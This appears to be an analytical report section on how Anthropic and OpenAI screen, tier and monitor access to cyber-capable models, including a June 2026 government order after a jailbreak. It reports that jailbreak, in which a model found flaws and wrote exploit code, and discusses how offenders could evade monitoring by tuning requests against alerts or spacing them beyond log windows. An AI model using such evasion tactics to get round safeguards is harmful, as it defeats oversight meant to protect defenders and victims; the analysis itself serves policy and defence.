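### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a less demanding check and many more users. When it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company hoped that very few users would need to join the scheme, because it planned to move from restricting whole accounts to judging individual requests.

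By 14 April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and proposes objective criteria, such as know-your-customer checks, that software could increasingly apply. A week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI also restricted its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, pointed out that users who wanted the best tools had to fill in another application form after showing their ID.

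OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version for verified users wrote one but refused to try it on a live website, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber did so.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for organisations that attack systems with permission. To measure the difference, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these results:

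| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference to these requests. It can still be useful, because OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty and most defenders mainly do other work. For dangerous work, the important step is from Blue to Red, where OpenAI asks for stronger verification.

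OpenAI was even more cautious with Astra, the first model it planned to release after finding that the model met its threshold for "critical" cyber capability. Under the right conditions, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. On 1 September OpenAI said that only a small group, including the US government and some companies in its trusted access programme, would get Astra's full cyber capabilities at first. It declined to name the companies. By November OpenAI had reduced Astra's refusals for customers with Daybreak Red, while those with Blue still had the ordinary safeguards, according to its help page. Even customers with Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model.

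The two companies have therefore ended up with similar systems, although OpenAI at first criticised selective access while Anthropic was already practising it. Both now admit individuals to a basic tier and reserve the most dangerous help for organisations that pass a closer review.

### What a verified customer can lose

Screening also strengthens deterrence, since a verified firm is easier to find than an anonymous user and usually has more money to lose. It also risks its reputation, because Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a testing firm would then have to explain the change to its clients. Some firms advertise their acceptance, which would make an expulsion more embarrassing. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security company's admission to Anthropic's programme in August.

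This works less well on a firm's employees. If a tester secretly uses his employer's access to rob a bank, he keeps the money and his employer loses the account. The firm therefore has a reason to supervise him, and Anthropic's rules for the two higher tiers push it to do so. The firm must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outbound network connections. It can add only people who belong to the team named in its application. If it exceeds its maximum number of users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes somebody.

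The tiers also fit the earlier calculation of when a check is worth its cost. Suppose an in-depth review costs $2,000 per applicant and stops half of the offenders, and that one applicant in 100,000 is an offender. Leaving aside monitoring and wrongful refusals, the review is worthwhile only if each offender would do more than $400 million of damage. An attack on a power grid might do that much, but the misuse of a tool for sorting security alerts probably wouldn't. If attackers are especially keen to apply, so that one applicant in 1,000 is an offender, the threshold falls to $4 million, which would justify the review for many more kinds of work.

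Tiers also reduce the harm from wrong decisions. Someone who applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets Defense Access while the review continues, instead of being refused completely.

Matching the tiers to the harm is harder than their names imply. A flaw in a web browser or an operating system can expose hospitals, banks and power companies at once. A customer in the Red Team tier who develops an exploit for such a flaw might do as much damage as one who tests a single power grid, but only the latter customer needs a review involving the government.

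Companies can also restrict what users receive. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users have direct access to the model and much lower when they get only a finished product of this kind. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its cyber models into security products and services, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A list of flaws still has some value to an attacker, particularly if many organisations use the software. But these products can help a small hospital that has no security specialists and would never qualify for direct access.

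### Delays and exclusions

A legitimate defender may need help before anyone has checked their credentials. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days, and it later set the separate targets in the table. Its Red Team reviews now take more than two weeks because of high demand. OpenAI also warned in April that verifying users would take time. Even a two-day wait is too long for a company whose network is under attack, as Hugging Face's was. Defenders can avoid this problem by applying in advance, but organisations with no full-time security staff are probably the least likely to do so.

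Independent researchers face a more lasting restriction, because both companies let them apply only for the basic tier. Anthropic's Defense Access includes checking whether a flaw is real, which covers much of the work of bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development. At OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to get Daybreak Blue, but on Astra they still have the same safeguards as everyone else.

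There is some reason to treat individuals differently from firms. They usually have less money and no employer to supervise them, so the threat of losing access may be weaker. But reputation can matter more to a self-employed researcher than to a large company, which can survive a scandal. Anthropic and OpenAI are screening for affiliation as well as for skill and conduct. A new employee at a bank can use Red Team Access, while an independent researcher with ten years of public CVE credits cannot, despite having given better evidence of honest work.

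The evidence that Anthropic accepts is also easier for big organisations to provide. A listed company can submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report, while a small business may have to pay for a security certificate or run a bug bounty programme for a year. Anthropic has made this easier for testing firms, since even a very small one may qualify with a single recent CVE credit. Members of Project Glasswing had a larger advantage, because they could use Mythos-class models for months before most of their competitors and now enter the highest tier automatically.

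The initial restriction was defensible because it was meant to let the makers of important software repair it before attackers had similar tools, but how well it worked is less clear. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that only 217 had led to fixes after seven months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed, giving more people access to find them will help less than the number of discoveries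 suggests, at least until repairs catch up.

### When someone else uses the account

A company can use identity checks and certificates to verify who applied for access, but not who is using the account six months later. Verified accounts are more attractive to thieves when they provide better access. A thief who takes one over gets the customer's access without incurring the cost *k* of the credential, and he has no reputation with the company to lose.

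Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list stolen credentials among seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to AI models. They recommend established precautions, such as granting people only the access they need and ending it after a set time. Evaluators often get deeper access than customers, but the same precautions make sense for customer accounts.

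Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to steal a verified user's access. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't easily capture, in its two higher tiers. On 15 December 2026 it will extend this rule to Defense Access and stop accepting API keys (strings of characters that let software use an account) there. Until then, each key must expire within seven days. OpenAI uses physical security keys for a similar purpose and restricts GPT-6 Cyber to network addresses the customer has listed.

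None of this helps much against an insider, or against a thief who controls an employee's computer while she is logged in. To catch them, the AI company must monitor the account for changes in how it is used, such as a firm that tests banks in Ohio starting to attack a hospital abroad. Reviewers will find it harder to see a gradual change if the customer has zero data retention.

### The missing results

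In their announcements and help pages, neither company reports how many people have applied, how many it has refused, or how many verified users it has caught misusing its models. OpenAI gave its figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams as a target for expansion. The number of vulnerabilities found under Glasswing is some evidence of the value of giving legitimate users access, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic keeps attackers out.

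Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate the share of offenders that screening stops or the share of honest applicants it wrongly excludes. The share of applicants refused at each tier, with separate figures for individuals and small firms, would help in estimating wrongful exclusions. Testers hired to apply under false pretences could help in estimating how many offenders are stopped. A count of verified users caught misusing the models would also help, though it would probably miss some customers whose conversations the company doesn't store.

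## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

The access programmes for cybersecurity work give extra help to people who can show a credential. In June 2026 the US government imposed a much cruder restriction when it ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from everyone who was not American.

### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cyber work, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview.

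At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with an order that took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both Claude models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic would need a government licence to restore access for any of them, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

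The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

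Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

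On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to important new models and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

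Foreign nationals therefore regained access to Fable 5 on the same terms as Americans. The lasting change was in which requests the model would answer, and it applied to all users.

### How little nationality reveals

Nationality is weak evidence of intent because most of Claude's users are foreign. According to Anthropic, the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude.ai use in 2025, so about 78% took place abroad. Some users live outside their home country, so location doesn't match nationality exactly, but it is close enough for a rough calculation.

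If 95% of offenders were foreign, compared with 78% of legitimate users, learning that a user is foreign would multiply the odds that he is an offender by 95/78, or about 1.2. Even if every offender were foreign, the multiplier would be less than 1.3. By comparison, the professional credential in the earlier example changed the odds by a factor of 30.

If one user in 100,000 is an offender and all offenders are foreign, a ban on foreigners turns away about 78,000 legitimate users for each offender. The identity check in the earlier example turned away about 2,000, which was already a lot.

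The ban probably would not stop every offender, because some are likely to be American and others able to pass as American. Someone who wants to hold a hospital to ransom, for example, may be a US citizen. The people the government feared most were also among those best able to get around the order. A foreign intelligence service can steal an American's account or set up an American company, which a student in Brazil who wants help with her code cannot do.

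The legal definition of a foreign national made the test even cruder. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition excludes lawful residents of the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore keep using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa could not.

Some US export rules already use a better test than nationality alone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes a rule for military technology under which an employee isn't barred just for their nationality, and the employer can instead look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties there. Just Security recommends that AI companies screen their staff the same way, and check most closely the few people who could copy a model or disable its safeguards.

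This matters a lot to the companies, because roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that shutting out foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But investigating someone's travel and contacts takes much longer than checking a passport, so a company can do it for a few thousand employees but not for all its customers.

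### The case for the order and the case against it

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that US officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models. Mayer Brown, a law firm that doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the officials factual grounds for this fear.

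David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak came from a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. Rozenshtein reports him saying that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

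Both accounts suggest that officials mainly wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and used nationality as the legal means to do it. Export law governs foreigners' access to technology, and it lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by private letter. If withdrawal was the aim, it is fairer to judge the order as an emergency recall than as an attempt to screen users.

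There is a good argument for a recall when nobody yet knows how bad a flaw is, because the government can restore access in a fortnight but a hospital can't undo an attack. The argument is much weaker if attackers can get the same help from other models, as Anthropic's tests indicate. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave users the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic denies. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing, because the company named the models it tested and the government dropped the order after a fix aimed at one technique. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish.

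The shutdown also took a useful tool away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that cutting off allies overnight encourages other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. If they do, American companies will have fewer foreign users to screen or monitor.

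Other critics objected to the procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked for the evidence of risk behind the order. They also asked whether officials had tested rival models by the same standard and given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risk and had not needed a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

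It is also unclear whether the government had the power to issue the order. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model itself, and the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over this.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for remedies in proportion to the problem. Anthropic could, for example, have sent every security-related request to an older model while it trained the new classifier. That would have closed the gap for both American and foreign attackers and let everyone else keep working.

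### What it would cost to check everyone

Checking users' identities beforehand might not have enabled Anthropic to avoid the shutdown. It was already introducing identity checks in April, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported. But it accepts driving licences, which many foreigners in the United States hold, so a completed check might not have established a user's nationality. Many people also use Claude through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that business customers may have to work out which of their employees and contractors can reach a restricted model, even indirectly through an automated agent.

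Requiring proof of citizenship would exclude some Americans too. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, estimated in 2024 that about 21 million American citizens of voting age couldn't readily produce such proof.

A check that only establishes identity would be easier but still expensive for a service with very many users. The table gives a rough cost for each user asked to complete one. The fee is Wybitul's figure of just under $2, rounded up, and Anthropic has said that a check typically takes under five minutes. The other values are guesses.

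| Cost | Assumption | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | One commercial identity check | $2.00 |
| Time | Five minutes at $20 an hour | $1.67 |
| Lost access | 5% give up or lack documents, and lose $200 each | $10.00 |
| Leaked papers | 1% chance of a leak that costs each user $500 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $18.67 |

For 100 million users, the total is almost $1.9 billion, about a tenth of which is the fee. Most of the cost falls on people who do nothing wrong. The largest item, the loss to people who give up, is the least certain, because they may switch to another company's model and lose very little.

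Most offenders have valid papers, so suppose the check stops one in ten of them. If one user in 100,000 is an offender and monitoring would prevent none of the harm, each offender would have to do nearly $19 million of damage for checking everyone to be worthwhile. A few might do that much with a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself, but hardly anyone could with a model that refuses such work. This again favours checking people only when they ask for the dangerous capability.

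### Where the identity papers go

The risk of a leak is real. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, announced that an intruder had broken into the systems of an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that the intruder might have obtained photos of government identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. People can't replace their faces, and replacing a passport takes far longer than changing a stolen password.

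Anthropic and OpenAI also use outside companies for identity checks and ask for documents mainly when something about an account has raised a question. Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic may ask for an identity document, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman said the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal.

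Both companies also check ages. If Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, it disables the account until the user proves otherwise through another contractor, Yoti. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the images immediately after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult mistaken for a teenager can keep using a restricted version, or remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to the verification company Persona, which deletes it within seven days. The law requires the check in some places, and users in Italy who miss the deadline can lose access to their accounts until they complete it, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

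Quick deletion works well for age checks because the company only needs to know whether the user is an adult. But to deter misuse, the company needs to be able to tell the police months later who used an account. It could keep the verified name and delete the photographs. A leak would then do less damage, but it could still connect real names to private conversations.

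## The 30-day log rule for Claude and its replacement

Verifying a user's identity helps investigators only if someone has kept a record of what that user did. Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers could use all its generally available models with zero data retention, which meant that classifiers checked each request as it arrived and Anthropic then discarded the text. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June. Many customers objected, and within three months the company had announced a system that lets customers keep the logs themselves.

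### What a stored log adds

Some attacks can't be detected from any single exchange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Defenders routinely ask each of these questions, but together they may suggest a break-in.

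A rough calculation shows how much the combination can help. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of them attackers, and each user sends 100 requests. Suppose also that 10% of an attacker's requests are mildly suspicious, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Reviewers who read every suspicious request would read about a million from innocent users and 100 from attackers. If they looked only at users with ten or more suspicious requests, they would probably find five or six of the attackers and no innocent users.

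This result wouldn't hold for real users, because their suspicious requests don't occur at random. The hospital's security engineer sends them all day and would easily exceed the threshold of ten. Somebody would have to read the engineer's requests to see that they concern the hospital's own network.

A company can do some of this counting without keeping any text. Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers. But a company needs the text to check whether a flag was a false alarm, and to search for attacks that its classifiers didn't yet recognise. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, a company with logs can find out who had already used it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) lists catching novel attacks and reducing false positives among Anthropic's stated reasons for the new rule.

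### The rule of 9 June

The rule covers Mythos-class models (including Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5) and later models of similar ability. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Individual subscribers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The change affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn storage on or stay with older models. Forrester warned its clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated.

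By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

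Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms also hold legal files or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

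In an August risk report, Anthropic had called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but accepted that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models, and a day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would relax its rule.

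### Two ways to monitor without keeping the logs

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, so the work had presumably begun before OpenAI's announcement. The new system lets customers store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

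OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across stored conversations, but it alerts OpenAI when it finds one. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the alert's category and severity but not the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can then appeal and may choose to share the evidence.

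| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer, if it chooses | Customer |
| Who investigates alerts | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
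| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No conversations | Category and severity only |

Both designs depend on trust in the software. A program has to decrypt conversations to scan them, wherever they are stored, so a promise that employees can't read them is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in the weeks around the two announcements that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

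Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached customers only in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprises could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) describes the release in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* as a public beta for eligible organisations. It is available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. Amazon and Google operate the safeguards themselves for customers of their own Claude services, so those customers' data stays in the cloud company's environment.

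In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models for internal work with no log retention. *Covered Models* notes that the instant classifiers still apply to these customers and that Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

### When the customer reviews its own alerts

Giving alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. Suppose a thief steals a bank's password and uses its account to write malware. The bank wants to stop him, and its staff can find out within minutes whether the employee whose name is on the account sent the requests, while Anthropic would have to guess. If each alert takes $50 of staff time to investigate and one in 100 reveals a stolen account, the bank pays $5,000 for each stolen account it finds, which is probably much less than a thief inside its systems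 could cost it.

A rogue employee who attacks outsiders is a harder case. The bank doesn't bear most of the harm, but it could face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it has good reason to stop him. It has less reason to tell anyone else, and might dismiss him quietly without warning his next employer.

The arrangement fails when the customer is the offender. If the extortionist from the earlier example set up a sham security firm and obtained Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, he would receive the alerts about his own attack. He could ignore them, or use them to learn which requests attract attention and adjust his methods until the alerts stopped. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention whether Anthropic would receive the alerts too. Anthropic could still act on anything its instant classifiers caught, but it stored logs to catch what those classifiers miss.

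OpenAI's system deals with this case better, because the alert reaches somebody outside the customer's control. OpenAI can't tell from the category and severity whether the customer is an extortionist or a legitimate security firm, but it can threaten to close the account and invite the customer to explain. Because an innocent firm has a strong reason to share the relevant conversations and a guilty one has a strong reason to withhold them, silence is some evidence of guilt, though weaker evidence when the customer is a law firm that must keep its clients' secrets.

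OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers. In the stricter form of withdrawal, which it may use to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. It must first notify the customer in writing, which protects honest customers from secret surveillance but also gives anyone misusing the model time to stop or switch providers.

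The size of the gap depends on whom Anthropic considers eligible. The banks that helped to design the system have known owners, large assets and regulators of their own, so the threat of liability already gives them reason to behave. Anthropic probably loses little by monitoring them less closely. It would need to check a two-year-old consultancy with few assets much more carefully before giving up the ability to read its flagged conversations.

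Software companies that build products on Claude are also gatekeepers, and they are another difficult case. The person misusing the model may be their customer, and banning him would cost them revenue, as it would cost Anthropic. They may also have fewer investigators than Anthropic and see less of the misuse. An attacker who spreads his work over accounts at five such companies might look harmless to each, and if the logs sit in five separate cloud accounts, it is unclear whether anyone would see the whole pattern.

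Anthropic hopes to have a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users with minimal or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system could examine a customer's logs without any employee reading them. But unless Anthropic could receive its findings, an offending customer would still be the only one to learn of them.

### Breaches, courts and other uses

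Any stored conversation can be stolen. A 30-day limit helps, because a single theft exposes at most a month of ordinary traffic. Flagged conversations are kept longer, and they may be the most embarrassing to the users who wrote them, even when the flag was a mistake. Moving the logs to each customer's cloud account avoids creating one large target at Anthropic, but logs can still be stolen from a customer with poor security. Zero data retention would have avoided that risk, because no logs would be stored.

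Customers also worry that a company will find new uses for data it collected for safety. Anthropic has promised to use data kept under the rule only for safety and not to train models on it. The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal shows why a promise may not be enough. If its test questions leaked into a model's training data, the test would be worthless, and the foundation might never find out. Customers that keep the logs themselves don't have to trust the AI company as much.

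A court can order a company to keep logs it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT users, including people who had erased their conversations or used a temporary chat. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

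OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after more than four months in which it had to keep the deleted conversations of millions of people unconnected to the dispute over newspaper articles. Wang formally lifted the order in October, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. The logs already saved remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

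A court could do the same to Anthropic's 30-day logs. Neither company has said whether a court could reach logs in a customer's cloud account during a lawsuit against the AI company, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. A lawsuit against the customer is a more obvious danger. If a bank stores a month of its employees' conversations with Claude, its opponents in a lawsuit can ask for them as possible evidence.

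### Self-censorship

People may also stop asking legitimate questions if they think somebody is keeping a record. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Millions of people learned of the monitoring at almost the same time, so researchers could compare what they read and searched for before and afterwards.

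Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney estimated that views fell immediately by almost 30%, and that an upward trend before June became a downward one. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable change. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble or embarrass them. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with the US government fell, but only by a few per cent. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

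The Google study is more convincing because it compared many terms in several countries at once. Wikipedia's figures are more easily affected by news events. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and some decline would have followed anyway. Both studies support the idea that people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

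Even when logging deters only a few users from asking questions, almost all of them are innocent. If it made 2% of a million users drop a sensitive question, 20,000 people would go without an answer. With one offender in 100,000 users, at most ten of those people could have been planning serious harm. Some of the others would have lost nothing important, but some might have been asking about an overdose or an abusive partner.

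The June rule doesn't explain most of this. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, and employees of a bank usually know that their employer can monitor their work. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could even make some employees more cautious, because their employer's security team, unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, knows who they are and can get them dismissed. Pogorelec reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, which may help a little, but the employer has the conversations in its own storage.

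### Whether 30 days is long enough

Anthropic argues that it must keep data for a meaningful period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that it has not explained why that period should be 30 days. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary business logs for up to 30 days by default, so Anthropic may have chosen the number more by convention than by calculation. Pharmacies must keep their cold-medicine logbooks for much longer, but those contain far less private information.

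How much a short period loses depends on how quickly misuse comes to light. Suppose an undiscovered attack is equally likely to be discovered on any given day, and the average delay is *μ* days. If the company keeps logs for *L* days, the share of attacks it discovers before deleting the original requests is

1 − *e*^(−*L*/*μ*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The table gives some results.

| Average delay before discovery | Logs kept 7 days | Logs kept 30 days | Logs kept a year |
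|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90 days | 7% | 28% | 98% |

Keeping logs for a year instead of 30 days takes about 12 times as much storage. If attacks take ten days to discover on average, the longer period preserves the evidence for only one more attack in 20. If they take 90 days, it more than triples the share of attacks whose evidence still exists at discovery. A month therefore seems enough for automated systems that notice patterns within days, but too short for attacks that are discovered only when a victim finds an intruder months later. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its discovery times, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth.

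A patient attacker can also exploit the limit by spacing his requests more than a month apart, although the hospital may repair the flaw while he waits. Anthropic's longer retention period for flagged content makes this tactic riskier, because one suspicious request can remain on file for up to two years. A company could also keep its classifiers' labels for longer than the conversations. Reviewers would then know that an account had been flagged for the same concern in March, June and September, though they could no longer check whether the first two flags were false alarms.

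It is unclear how long data would be stored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack reported that customers would keep the data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period its automated systems examine. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to know how long to wait between requests, but also prevents customers from judging how much protection they get for storing the data.

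## What Anthropic's bans of malicious accounts show

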